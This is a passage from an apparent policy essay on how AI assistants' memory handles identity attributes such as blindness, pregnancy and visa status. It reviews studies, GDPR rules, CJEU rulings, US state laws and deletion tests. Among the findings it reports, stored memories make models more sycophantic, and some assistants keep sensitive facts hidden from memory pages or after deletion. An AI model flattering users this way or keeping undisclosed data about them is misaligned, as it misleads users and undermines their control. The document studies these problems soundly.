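The study is only indirect evidence about identity attributes, because the researchers asked participants to leave out sensitive information, so few of the memories probably concerned health or religion. They also selected the pairs in which memory had changed the reply most. A memory of a user's disability might be more useful than these memories when it is relevant and less welcome when it isn't.

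Memory can also narrow the range of answers a user gets. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,000 preferences from real conversations and paired each with an open question in the same category but a different setting. If someone liked Python for one kind of cloud program, the question might ask for a programming language for something else. Six models answered each question ten times. With a memory system, all ten replies gave essentially the same answer for about 34% of the questions, compared with 6% without memory and 9.5% when the model had the full chat history. Entropy, which measures how evenly the replies spread over different answers, was 34.7% lower with a memory system than with the full history. Asking for variety, raising the randomness of the output and allowing more reasoning did not close the gap.

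In this test, as in the one by Bensal and colleagues, the full conversation did much less harm than the notes extracted from it. A likely reason is that a short note gives one remark more weight than it had among months of other talk. Tan and colleagues left out facts about people's backgrounds, so they did not test whether "the user is blind" would narrow Robin's career suggestions in the same way, though it plausibly would.

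Personalisation can make answers differ more between users even as it narrows the range each user sees. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 people put the same questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without user history but only 35% of the time in people's own accounts. On a medical question with one right answer, the personal accounts between them gave all four options, so some users got a wrong answer.

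### Outdated entries

An entry that is correct when the system writes it can be wrong a year later. People change their names, pregnancies end, and student visa holders switch to work visas.

A new name is the easiest of these to handle because the user usually announces it, but the system may keep the old entry beside the new one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 74 questions about facts that had changed. Two Qwen models answered every question correctly when given the newest statement and three unrelated ones. When the researchers swapped one unrelated statement for the outdated version, accuracy fell to 44.6% for the smaller model and 87.8% for the larger, although they had told the models that later statements replaced earlier ones. Every new error repeated the old fact. The test probably exaggerates the problem, because many of the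 "new" facts were false (for example, that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*) and the models may have preferred what they already knew.

Poikarayil and colleagues recommend that systems retire old entries or mark them inactive while keeping a record of the change. But if the old entry is a transgender user's former name, deleting it is better, because the user may want no trace of it and a record of the change could reveal to someone else that they are transgender.

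A pregnancy is harder, because the user may never say that it has ended. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier fact untrue without mentioning it. In one, a user who cycles to work reports a broken leg months later. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ordinary models, got 55.2% right overall, and GPT-5.4 got 15.7%. These scores combine three kinds of question. One kind assumes the old fact is still true, which makes it a poor test for identity, because people are seldom wrong about whether they are pregnant. The more realistic kind is an ordinary request whose answer depends on the change. On those, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 71% of the time when the new remark concerned the same attribute as the old fact, and 55% when the connection was indirect.

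Someone who has miscarried might ask only when it is safe to start running again. If the assistant's memory still lists them as pregnant, it could reply with advice for expectant mothers, which would be cruel as well as wrong. An expiry date would remove the entry after a birth, but too late to help after a miscarriage in the third month.

A change of visa affects other entries too, such as how many hours the user may work. Chao and colleagues built a system that reviews related entries whenever new information arrives and marks those that are no longer true. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%, but the system still got only 32 to 43% of ordinary requests right.

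### Would a relevance check cure the problem?

Someone who favours storing identity attributes can accept all this and reply that the problem is how the assistant uses them. On this view, the entry saying Robin is blind is true, and the assistant only needs to check that an entry is relevant to the request before using it.

The evidence supports part of that reply. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a filter that discards memory entries whose similarity to the question falls below a set level. At the strictest setting, leakage failures fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. A second filter, in which another model chose the entries, cut leakage failures to 31% and raised failures to use a helpful memory only from 19% to 27%, but it left sycophancy almost unchanged.

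Other checks had the same trade-off. Hu and colleagues tested five ways of screening or condensing entries after retrieval. Those that reduced over-personalisation most also tended to make the assistant worse at recalling what it should, and none scored close to a model without memory. Xiang and colleagues told a model to use memory only when appropriate. This helped when an entry contradicted the evidence, but it reduced correct personalisation by 13 to 21%. Asking the model "Are you sure?" made results worse on average.

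Part of the difficulty is that the system should check whether an attribute ought to change the answer, not whether it is relevant to the question. People often write about salary negotiation and gender together, so a similarity filter could well pass Robin's gender to the model when she asks how firmly to negotiate. Deciding whether the answer ought to differ for her requires the same judgement that the models got wrong.

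Two results suggest that models can learn some of this judgement. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, the best compromise came from an instruction that a program had refined using examples of failures. It told the model to sort memories by how directly they bore on the request and never to treat the user's beliefs as fact. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained a predictor on participants' choices. Where people had a clear preference, the predictor picked the reply they preferred 72.8% of the time, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2 as a judge. This is close to the participants' own consistency, as they repeated 73.9% of their clear choices three days later. However, the predictor compares two finished replies, so an assistant using it would have to write both.

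A relevance check can therefore reduce the harm from storing an attribute, but none of these checks eliminated the misuse while keeping the benefit. Until one does, an entry on Robin's gender would improve a few replies and could distort many others.

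## Data minimisation and the test of necessity

If storing a fact improves a few replies but distorts other replies, whether to keep it depends on what the assistant needs it for. European data protection law applies the same standard to every organisation that keeps records about people. Under the principle of data minimisation, an organisation should hold only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, makes this principle binding on companies that serve people in the EU, including American ones. Personal data is any information about an identifiable person. Processing is almost anything done with that information, so an assistant processes Robin's data when it saves a memory entry and again when it gives the entry to the model.

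The GDPR would not normally protect Robin in the United States, but it would if she spent a term at a university in Dublin.

### What the GDPR requires

Five rules in the regulation bear directly on memory.

| Rule | Wording | For a memory entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation (Article 5) | "collected for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" | The company must know what the entry is for before saving it |
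| Data minimisation (Article 5) | "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary in relation to the purposes" | The entry should contain no more than that purpose needs |
| Accuracy (Article 5) | "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date" | The company must correct or erase a wrong entry |
| Storage limitation (Article 5) | "for no longer than is necessary for the purposes" | The entry needs an end date or a review |
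| Protection by default (Article 25) | "only personal data which are necessary for each specific purpose" | The original settings must meet the test before the user changes anything |

Article 9 is stricter about special-category data and prohibits processing it unless one of ten exceptions applies. This category covers data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. It includes Robin's blindness and pregnancy, which are health data, but not her gender, age or visa.

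Most of the exceptions concern areas such as employment law, medical care and court cases, and none covers data that a company merely needs to fulfil a contract. In practice, a consumer assistant therefore needs explicit consent, meaning that the user must expressly agree to the processing for a specified purpose. When Robin says "I'm blind, so describe the chart in words", Robin hasn't agreed to the assistant keeping that fact after it describes the chart. "Remember that I'm blind" comes much closer to explicit consent. Ordinary consent to a memory feature is probably not enough for facts about health or religion unless the company makes clear, when it asks, that the feature will keep them.

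### Four questions for a memory entry

A designer can turn these rules into a test:

1. What is the purpose of keeping this entry?
2. Does that purpose need this fact?
3. Would a less revealing fact serve it as well?
4. When does the purpose end?

The result of the necessity test depends largely on how narrowly the company defines its purpose. If the purpose is "personalising the assistant", every fact about Robin is necessary, including her visa and her age. If it is "making charts and images usable for her", the company needs to know that she is blind but not that she has a visa. The GDPR requires purposes to be "specified" in order to prevent definitions as broad as the first.

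The purpose can also change between when Robin shares a fact and when the assistant reuses it. She mentioned her blindness to get one chart described. Under the GDPR, a company may reuse data for a compatible purpose, and compatibility depends on how closely the two purposes are linked, how sensitive the data are and how the reuse could affect the person. Describing her next chart is very close to the original purpose, while adding her disability to the wording of a web search is much further from it.

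On the second and third questions, the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection* states that an organisation should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means. Two judgments from 2025 show what this requires in practice.

### A railway that asked for every customer's title

In *Mousse contre Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), SNCF Connect* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered whether a railway needs to know its customers' gender. The French company SNCF Connect required everyone who bought a ticket online to tick "Monsieur" or "Madame". Mousse, an LGBT+ association, complained to the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, which closed the complaint on the grounds that addressing customers by title was accepted practice in business letters.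 Mousse appealed to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, which asked the CJEU how to interpret the GDPR.

SNCF Connect could rely on its contracts with customers to collect their titles only if the titles were objectively indispensable to carrying out those contracts, not merely useful. The court accepted that a railway has to write to its passengers and that this can include polite forms of address. But a generic greeting would serve the same purpose without revealing anyone's gender. The railway seemed to use such greetings already, and a passenger who chose the wrong title would still get the same journey.

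That last observation suggests a quick check for a memory entry, which is to ask what would go wrong if it were false. If Robin's assistant recorded her age as 33 instead of 23, hardly any reply would be worse, but if it recorded that she was sighted, her charts would be useless to her.

SNCF Connect also argued that it needed to know customers' gender for night trains, where some carriages are reserved for one gender, and for assistance to disabled passengers. The court replied that the company could ask only the customers who wanted those services. Robin's pronouns are a similar case. An assistant replying to her in English calls her "you", and needs "she" only when it writes about her, for example in a biography for a conference programme. It could ask for her pronouns then. In French the question would come up more often, because many adjectives change with the person's gender, although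 a careful writer can often avoid them.

The railway's fallback argument was that customers had a right to object afterwards to having their title on file. The Council of State asked whether this counted in the railway's favour, and the CJEU held that it did not, because a right to object arises only once the processing is lawful and so cannot help to make it lawful. AI companies could make a similar argument by pointing to a settings page where Robin can delete an entry, but by the same reasoning, that option does not show that the assistant needed to save the entry.

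*CJEU finds customers' title is not necessary data* (Van Quathem and Bertrand, 2025) notes that the ruling also requires a court to consider what customers would reasonably expect when a company relies on its own legitimate interests. In the CJEU's view, people buying a train ticket do not expect the railway to process their gender. Users' expectations of an assistant are harder to establish. Someone who has used ChatGPT for a year may expect it to remember a passing remark, but a new user may not.

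*Mousse* is weaker as a precedent for assistants in one respect. The railway required customers to give their titles, whereas Robin volunteered her information, and the court considered only processing without consent. A company with valid consent doesn't have to prove that its contract or its interests require the data. It must still follow the principles in Article 5, since the court also repeated that they apply to all processing. If Robin agrees to let the assistant remember her blindness so that it can describe charts, minimisation would still count against recording the name of her eye condition.

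France's Council of State later applied the ruling to SNCF Connect, as reported in Particle News' *France's Council of State prohibits mandatory use of Mr or Ms*.

### A register that recorded the wrong gender

Two months after *Mousse*, in *Deldits*, the CJEU considered an existing record that was wrong (*GDPR and transgender identity*, 2025). VP, an Iranian refugee, received asylum in Hungary in 2014 because of his transgender identity. His medical certificates described him as a man who had been born female, but the Hungarian asylum authority registered him as female. In 2022 he asked for a correction, and the authority refused because he had not proved that he had undergone surgery.

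The court held that the accuracy of data depends on why an organisation collected them. If the register existed to identify people, the entry would appear to refer to VP's "lived gender identity" and not the one assigned at birth. Hungary could not refuse to correct the entry on the ground that its law had no procedure for recognising a change of gender. The authority could ask for reasonable evidence, but not for proof of surgery. Requiring such proof undermined the essence of the rights to bodily integrity and private life, according to the passages collected in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025).

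*Mousse* counts against collecting gender where a service can work without it. *Deldits* supports recording gender correctly where an organisation keeps it, but gives an assistant no reason to start recording it. If an assistant has guessed from Robin's statistics homework that she is male and stored that guess, she has a right to have it corrected. The assistant would have no good reason to ask her for evidence, since nobody else's rights depend on the entry.

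The wording of a stored entry matters because its accuracy depends on its purpose. For a transgender man, "the user is male" is accurate when the assistant writes his biography but could be dangerously misleading when he asks which cancer screenings he needs. "Refer to the user as he" is accurate for its purpose and implies nothing about his body. Registers have the same ambiguity. EU Law Analysis (2026) describes a later case before Hungary's supreme court in which a woman asked for the "sex" entry in the population register to be changed from male to female, arguing that the register recorded "sex", not "sex at birth".

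### Storing a fact instead of guessing it

SNCF Connect could stop asking for a title and have none on file, but an assistant's model may guess when it has no information about a user. The company can therefore argue, as the railway could not, that storing what Robin said is less intrusive than inferring it again in every conversation, and that minimisation should favour storing it.

This is partly right, because a system that infers something about Robin is also processing data about her, so a guess is not automatically the more private option. The Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation separate from the EU, takes this view in its draft guidelines on language models. Rijo (2026), in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*, quotes a passage saying that a system may process personal data in its intermediate steps even if none appears in the initial input or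 the final output. A guess is also less accurate, as the experiments on inferred identity showed, and Robin can't correct a guess that exists only inside the model.

But *Mousse* requires comparing storage with any workable alternative. Instead of storing the fact or guessing it, the assistant could give an answer that suits everyone, ask Robin when the fact matters, or use what she said and discard it when the chat ends.

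The argument also assumes that a stored fact replaces the model's guess. Earlier experiments found that it does so only partly, since a model may still favour a stereotype over what the user stated. The argument would justify too much as well, because models can guess religion and sexual orientation, and a company could use the same reasoning to record both for every user. Under the GDPR, the company would also have to justify the guess.

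Minimisation therefore does not forbid storing a fact the user has stated, but the risk that the assistant will otherwise guess it is not reason enough to do so. The fact has to matter to the answers, and a neutral answer has to be inadequate. Robin's blindness meets both conditions in most conversations about charts. An assistant could describe every chart for every user, much as the railway could use one greeting for everyone, but this would lengthen millions of replies and still leave Robin with instructions such as "click the green button".

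### When an inference counts as special-category data

Three CJEU rulings make it likely that an inferred attribute gets the same protection as a stated one. In 2022 the court considered a Lithuanian law that made officials declare their spouses' names online. It treated the declarations as special-category data because someone's sexual orientation can be inferred from their spouse's name. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024 it held that customers' online orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data, even though a customer might be buying for somebody else.

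A memory entry reading "the user is probably Muslim" would therefore need explicit consent even if the user is Hindu. A background process that writes notes from old chats cannot obtain consent for a guess without revealing the guess, for example by asking a web developer who had only asked about screen readers, "Shall I remember that you are blind?" A system that stores only what users have stated avoids that problem.

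The law is less clear on a guess that exists only in a model's internal state while it composes an answer. The three rulings concerned data that organisations collected or published. If every clue counted, almost any long chat log would be special-category data, because names, recipes and neighbourhoods all hint at ethnicity or religion. A reasonable place to draw the line is where a system records the inference or treats the user differently because of it.

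The same issue arises under Californian law. Loomba and Leong (2026) note in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that the state's privacy act treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information. In their example, someone with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery recommendation for a friend who loves sponge cake. An assistant could conclude that the user is no longer allergic and save that inference, which would be both unwanted and inaccurate.

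### Instructions in place of identities

The main argument for instruction entries comes from the third question in the test, whether a less revealing fact would serve as well. How much these entries still reveal and how useful they are both depend on the attribute.

| Identity entry | Possible instruction entry | What it still reveals | What the assistant can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is blind | Describe images in words | Little | Adapt directions or maps for someone who can't see them |
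| The user is on a student visa | Suggest only campus jobs | Little, as many students want this | Warn her that dropping a course could affect her visa |
| The user is pregnant | Leave out alcohol and raw fish | A fair amount | Warn her about medicines |
| The user is Muslim | Suggest only halal food | Almost everything | Plan a trip around Ramadan |

The necessity test favours storing an instruction over an identity attribute only if the instruction serves the purpose as effectively. If Robin, who is blind, wants her charts described, "describe images in words" is all the assistant needs, and an entry saying that she is blind is excessive. If she wants every kind of answer to work for someone who can't see, that instruction is too narrow. A designer could add others, such as "lay out tables for a screen reader" and "don't refer to colours", but someone who read all three would conclude that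 she is blind, even if no single instruction revealed it.

When a need is specific to one group, an accurate instruction has to reveal the group. The clearest example is replacing "the user is Muslim" with "suggest only halal food". This does not avoid Article 9, because the religion follows from the instruction by simple deduction, as sexual orientation did from the spouses' names. A vaguer instruction, such as "no pork or alcohol", would fit more people but would allow beef that is not halal.

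The halal entry is still better than the identity entry because it limits what the assistant does with the fact. An assistant that has a note on the user's religion might let the note affect a reply about politics or marriage, as profiles affected emotional advice in the study by Fang and colleagues. A note about food gives the assistant much less reason to do this.

### What regulators have said about memory

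Regulators began discussing memory mainly because of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the data protection authorities for the EU's institutions, the UK, Spain and Turkey each published a document on agents, according to Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*.

The law firm Freshfields considers the Spanish guidance the most detailed in Europe. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* lists memory compartmentalisation, or keeping what a system remembers for different activities separate, among the guidance's safeguards. Mondaq's *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective* adds that the regulator wants companies to apply minimisation by restricting access, cataloguing the data they hold, filtering it and replacing names with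 codes. Compartments would suit identity attributes well. A system could tell the model that Robin is blind when a task involves an image and mention her pregnancy only for questions about health. This would also reduce the leakage between parts of a user's life that Pulipaka and colleagues measured. The guidance is not an enforcement ruling, as PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI* points out.

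In July 2026, France's CNIL and the country's AI and Digital Council published an exploratory note that sets no firm expectations. Unless' *What your agent remembers, and for how long* (2026), an article by a company that sells agents, reports that persistent memory is one of the note's four areas of risk. The Council of Europe's draft, which its data protection committee planned to adopt in November 2026, warns that memory functions may keep conversation history indefinitely. Rijo reports that the draft calls for organisations to keep an inventory of every memory store and to separate permission to read data from permission to create, change or delete it. The draft explains how an existing treaty applies to language models and creates no new duties.

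Ireland's Data Protection Commission has more direct influence, because it leads GDPR supervision of many of the large American technology companies. In its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, it announced that several companies had dropped plans to train models on users' private messages. It also told companies that they may not train on special-category data unless they comply fully with the GDPR, and it obtained commitments from several of them. But the statement concerns training, which is separate from storing details of a user's health or religion to answer that user, and the commission is still assessing other issues with agents and personalised tools.

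Hahn and Alva (2026), in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work*, conclude from the guidance and enforcement so far that regulators are applying ordinary privacy principles to AI rather than inventing new ones. If so, the rules for memory are mostly settled, but it is uncertain how regulators will apply them to products that save information without being asked.

### Stricter rules in US states

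The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so Robin's rights at home depend on her state. Most states with a general privacy law require a company to get consent before processing sensitive data. California instead lets people limit how a company uses such data. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. It would therefore treat a guess that Robin is pregnant much as it would treat a statement from her that she is.

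Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, passed in 2024, goes further. Even with the consumer's consent, a company may collect or process sensitive data only if this is "strictly necessary" to provide a specific product or service the consumer has requested. The act also bans the sale of sensitive data outright. Its list of sensitive data differs from the EU's in ways that matter to Robin.

| Robin's fact | Special-category data in the EU | Sensitive data in Maryland |
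|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | No | No, but being transgender or non-binary is |
| Blindness | Yes, as health data | Probably, as health data |
| Pregnancy | Yes, as health data | Yes, as health data |
| Student visa | No | Yes, as immigration status |
| Age | No | Not for an adult |

Suppose Robin, a Maryland resident, tells her assistant to remember that she is blind. The company can't provide the specific service she requested without storing that fact, so the entry should pass the necessity test. The case is harder if a background process saves the fact after she mentions it while asking for a description of a chart, because the assistant could describe the chart without saving anything.

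In *Mousse*, the CJEU repeated the EU rule that where parts of a service can operate independently, the company has to show necessity for each part. An assistant's memory is independent in this sense, because users can turn it off and still get answers. Under this rule, a company could not show necessity just by arguing that the user signed up for an assistant with a memory, which has to store things. Maryland's courts do not have to follow the CJEU, but the word "specific" in the state's law supports a similar reading. On that reading, Anthropic's refusal to store immigration status goes further than Maryland requires. Google's default, under which Gemini may use sensitive information from a user's chats, would be difficult to defend there.

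## What users can see, correct and delete

A company that cannot show it needs a memory entry can still argue that its users are in control. If Robin dislikes an entry, she can delete it in the settings, so keeping it until then does her no wrong. Under EU law, user control is no substitute for necessity, as *Mousse* showed, but plenty of users might accept the argument. It depends on Robin having chosen to store the fact, knowing it is there and being able to remove it.

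### Who chooses what ChatGPT saves

The best evidence on whether users choose what ChatGPT saves comes from real accounts. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Zannettou's team analyzed data that 80 regular ChatGPT users, nearly all in Europe or the United States, had requested from OpenAI and donated. Of the 2,050 memory entries in the data, only 4% came right after a message containing a word such as "remember", "save" or "store". The cue for saving a note was evidently often much weaker than a request, although saved notes supposedly depended on a strong cue. Under OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT could also save details that might be useful later.

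The team also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare each entry with the GDPR's definitions. It classed 28% of the entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data, most often about health. More than half of the participants had at least one special-category entry. These figures are rough, because human annotators who checked 100 entries agreed with the model only 74% of the time. Still, 7% is about 140 entries, and users had made only 84 requests of any kind. Even if every request had concerned health or religion, ChatGPT would have stored dozens of such facts unasked, and OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to do this.

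Garimella's larger collection, 12,112 entries from 766 users in India, Brazil, Pakistan and elsewhere, also suggests that users rarely ask for memories to be saved. A model labelled only 0.6% of the entries as showing signs of such a request. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, put the share at 4.6% for what appear to be the same 766 users. They counted command words in several languages, including misspelt ones, which probably explains much of the difference.

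The two collections seem to differ more on sensitive facts. Garimella classed only 0.7% of entries, from 46 users, as highly sensitive, compared with Zannettou's 7%. But Garimella's class was much narrower, covering matters such as addiction, immigration status, domestic violence and mental-health crises, whereas the GDPR's special categories include any fact about health or religion. Garimella also found 23 entries that amounted to medical records, some with drug names and doses. One recorded a user's belief that they might have antisocial personality disorder. OpenAI's rule may have made such entries rarer but did not prevent them.

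Zaman and Hoque found that memory sometimes turned a passing complaint into a lasting trait. In one example, which they reworded to protect the user, a question about a cough became an entry that read "experiences a persistent dry cough". They also report that 41% of entries contained health information, but this figure is hard to accept. Most of those entries held details such as age or occupation, and the model that labelled them also rated 82% of all entries as carrying no privacy risk.

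Users may welcome memories they didn't ask an assistant to save. Seven of the 12 disabled people whom Taheri and colleagues interviewed liked being remembered, and someone who knowingly leaves memory on has consented to some extent. But people can't consent this way if they don't know about memory, and one of the 12 learned only during the interview that assistants keep memories.

User controls also leave out people who are not users. Garimella found identifying details about other people in 703 entries, from more than a quarter of the users, such as children's names and ages, spouses' employers and the behaviour of ex-partners. If Robin's mother asks ChatGPT how to help her blind, pregnant daughter, the resulting entry belongs to the mother's account. Robin did not choose to have it stored and cannot see or delete it.

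### What the memory page leaves out

Users often misunderstand what memory is. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, most of them students, for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. Some believed that memory lasted only as long as one conversation, and others that the company trained the model on whatever they typed. One participant, who worked on AI, had never used the feature. Notices do not fully correct these misunderstandings. When Zaman and Hoque tested ChatGPT themselves, the "memory updated" message did not always appear when it saved something.

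Users can read their memory page, but researchers can't use real accounts to check whether it is complete, because nobody outside the company knows what else the company stores. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) therefore invented two users for *FORGETMENOT* and gave each 83 attributes, including religion, disability, immigration status and sexual preferences. They chose unusual values that an assistant could not easily guess. In June and July 2026, they fed these details to free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. The invented users mentioned the details in passing while asking for help with tasks such as emails and job applications, and never asked the assistant to remember anything.

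The researchers then deleted the chats, left memory alone, and looked for each attribute by reading the memory page, asking "What do you remember about me?", and asking about the attributes one by one. They counted an attribute as stored if it turned up in any of the three checks. The table gives percentages of the 83 attributes.

| Assistant | Found in any way | On the memory page | General question | One-by-one questions |
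|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7 | 39.8 | 31.3 | 71.1 |
| Replika | 59.0 | 38.6 | 42.2 | 48.2 |
| Copilot | 39.8 | 0 | 18.1 | 34.9 |
| Gemini | 33.7 | 0 | 16.9 | 30.1 |
| Claude | 31.3 | 25.3 | 6.0 | 25.3 |

On average, the share of attributes shown on the memory page was about 21 percentage points lower than the share revealed by one-by-one questions. The gap varied widely by product. Copilot and Gemini showed nothing on a memory page, though Google has since begun to add one. ChatGPT's page had a little over half as many attributes as its answers. Claude's page had as many as its answers, but not quite the same ones. Of the 26 attributes the researchers found in Claude by any method, five were missing from the page.

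Asking the assistant for an overview was less reliable than reading the page. Claude's page was the most complete, but Claude mentioned only five attributes when the researchers asked what it remembered. A user who only asks could conclude that the assistant stores almost nothing about them.

The researchers attribute the hidden facts to an internal memory that users cannot inspect. Alternatively, the system may not yet have removed information from the deleted chats. Either way, the page would not show Robin a fact that the assistant can still produce.

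In a second run, the invented users pasted in documents, such as an old email, that happened to contain words like "remember". The share of attributes stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1% for Copilot, from 31.3% to 47.0% for Claude, and from 80.7% to 84.3% for ChatGPT, whose additions included gender, sexual preferences and political orientation. An apparent request to remember something may therefore come from a pasted document rather than the user, so even the small share of entries that follow a command word may overstate how often people chose to store them.

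### Removing one fact from ChatGPT

If Robin wants to delete the entry on her pregnancy, she first has to find the right control, and many people don't. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 15 people a mock-up of an assistant with ordinary memory settings. They had each person send it a sensitive message, then imagine not wanting it to keep the information. All 15 used AI at least weekly and had previously wanted an assistant to forget something. Only three found the memory settings without help. Seven told the chatbot to forget the information, and two deleted the conversation.

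In ChatGPT, neither of those is enough. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the memory saved from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat. OpenAI's help page on memory lists several places where a fact may sit. For Robin, who has also uploaded a letter from her clinic and connected her Gmail account, the full procedure is:

1. Open Settings, then Personalization, then Memory, and delete the fact from the memory summary and from the saved memories, if her account shows both.
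2. Delete the chat in which she first mentioned the pregnancy, and every other chat that mentions it, including archived ones.
3. Delete the clinic's letter from Library, where ChatGPT keeps files.
4. Disconnect Gmail if it contains emails about appointments. Chats that already used those emails remain, so she has to delete them too.
5. Wait, because OpenAI warns that deletion takes time to spread through its systems.

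These shortcuts do not remove every mention of Robin's pregnancy. The summary may offer a "Don't mention this again" option, which makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up but leaves the source in place. "Delete and turn off memory" clears the whole summary, including the entry on her blindness, but does not delete her chats. If she later turned memory back on, ChatGPT could learn of the pregnancy again from those chats. Typing "forget that I'm pregnant" can remove a saved memory, but it creates another message that mentions the pregnancy, which she would also have to delete.

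It is hard for a user to find every chat that mentions an attribute she wants deleted. A list of sources sometimes appears beneath an answer that used remembered information, and it can lead her to a particular chat or email, but OpenAI says the list may not show every factor behind the answer. Deleting a chat also deletes everything else in it. If Robin mentioned her pregnancy halfway through a month of statistics homework, she can't delete the mention without losing the homework.

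OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. If Robin turns off the setting that lets ChatGPT refer to her chat history, OpenAI schedules the information ChatGPT remembered from her past chats to be deleted within 30 days. A court order can extend these periods.

Correcting a fact is easier than removing it. Robin can tell ChatGPT that something is wrong, type a correction into the summary or edit a saved memory. However, the summary has made corrections less precise. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, Deltarune complained that people could no longer manage ChatGPT's memories one by one. Another user worried that a detailed record of medication and follow-up dates would shrink to a line about insomnia and sleep medication. A forum staff member replied that the summary was not meant to replace saved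 memories, and users can switch back to the older list where the option exists. People who post such complaints pay unusually close attention to memory, but the argument from control depends most on these users.

### What remained after deletion

Jarin and colleagues also tested whether deletion works. They deleted the chats and memories on all five assistants, waited 48 hours, and asked about each attribute again. The table compares these answers with those from the earlier test, in which they deleted only the chats. It shows the percentage of answers that revealed the right fact, not the percentage of attributes stored.

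| Assistant | Details from ordinary chat: memory kept | Memory deleted | Details from pasted text: memory kept | Memory deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0 | 26.7 | 45.5 | 28.3 |
| Copilot | 24.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 1.9 |
| Replika | about 26 | 13.4 | about 21 | 17.8 |
| Gemini | 10.3 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 7.9 |
| Claude | 10.1 | 0.6 | 19.4 | 5.0 |

After deletion, ChatGPT still gave facts including that one of the invented users had come out, had received an H-1B work visa and had ulcerative colitis. In the runs based on ordinary chat, deletion removed only about a quarter of ChatGPT's correct answers but nearly all of Claude's and Gemini's.

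The researchers waited 48 hours to allow for the delays that companies acknowledge, but OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to delete what ChatGPT has taken from past chats, so some of this information may have disappeared later. The 30 days for logs are a weaker excuse, because records kept for safety and debugging should not affect answers. The test shows that a user who follows the deletion steps cannot count on prompt results, but only a second test after a month could show whether the facts stay permanently.

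The researchers report using ChatGPT's "delete all" option under saved memories and deleting every chat, but they do not mention the memory summary, which OpenAI introduced as they were starting. If the test accounts had it, that summary may have survived. The deletion system would then be less at fault, but the design would still be poor, because privacy researchers following the official instructions would have missed a place where ChatGPT kept the user's religion and health. The researchers had a similar problem with Gemini, whose documentation described an option to delete all memories that they could not find.

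With only two invented people, the exact percentages mean little. Copilot revealed facts in 23.8% of answers after deletion in one run and 1.9% in the other, and there is no obvious reason why memories from pasted text would be easier to delete. A quirk of a single account could explain a gap that large. ChatGPT's result is more reliable because its rate was high in both runs. Some attributes, such as relationship status, have so few possible values that a guess would sometimes be right, but this should have raised every assistant's rate about equally.

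### What people want an assistant to forget

A company that never stored the facts the law calls sensitive could still store other things that users want forgotten. Xu and colleagues asked 146 American users about times they had told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten, and sorted the 179 incidents into 15 categories. Some match the law's list, such as health, religion and politics, and ethnic background. Others, including negative self-image, quarrels with friends and moments of loneliness or shame, are not identity attributes. The survey included only people who had wanted something forgotten, so it doesn't show how common the wish is.

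People also disagree about whether an assistant should remember a given fact. One participant in the later test with the mock-up did not mind an assistant remembering race or religion, since a stranger could easily know them. Another wanted it to remember their professional background to avoid explaining it again. A third treated emotional confidences like diary entries, which were fine to write down but which the assistant should not bring up. Among the disabled people whom Taheri and colleagues interviewed, one would have let ChatGPT remember everything if nobody else could get into the account, while another did not want it to remember them at all.

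A fixed list of forbidden topics would exclude some details that users want remembered and allow others that they don't want stored. User control is worth having for that reason, but deleting entries afterwards gives people little control. An assistant could instead ask before it saves an entry, show where each entry came from, or let entries expire.

### Asking before saving

The simplest remedy is for the assistant to ask "Shall I remember this?" before it stores an identity attribute. This would satisfy the GDPR's requirement for explicit consent better than a general setting does, and the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted to be asked at that point. But when Taheri and colleagues proposed a control on each message, four of the eight participants who discussed it declined it. One objected that nobody can tell in advance when a fact will matter: "Can you define when those occur?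 I can't define that." Another said they did not notice when an assistant saved things, so they would not notice when it didn't.

A company could predict users' answers instead of asking them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which trained a model to predict which replies people would prefer, warns against treating such a prediction as consent to collect or keep personal information. A model may correctly predict that Robin would like her charts described, but that doesn't give it permission to record why.

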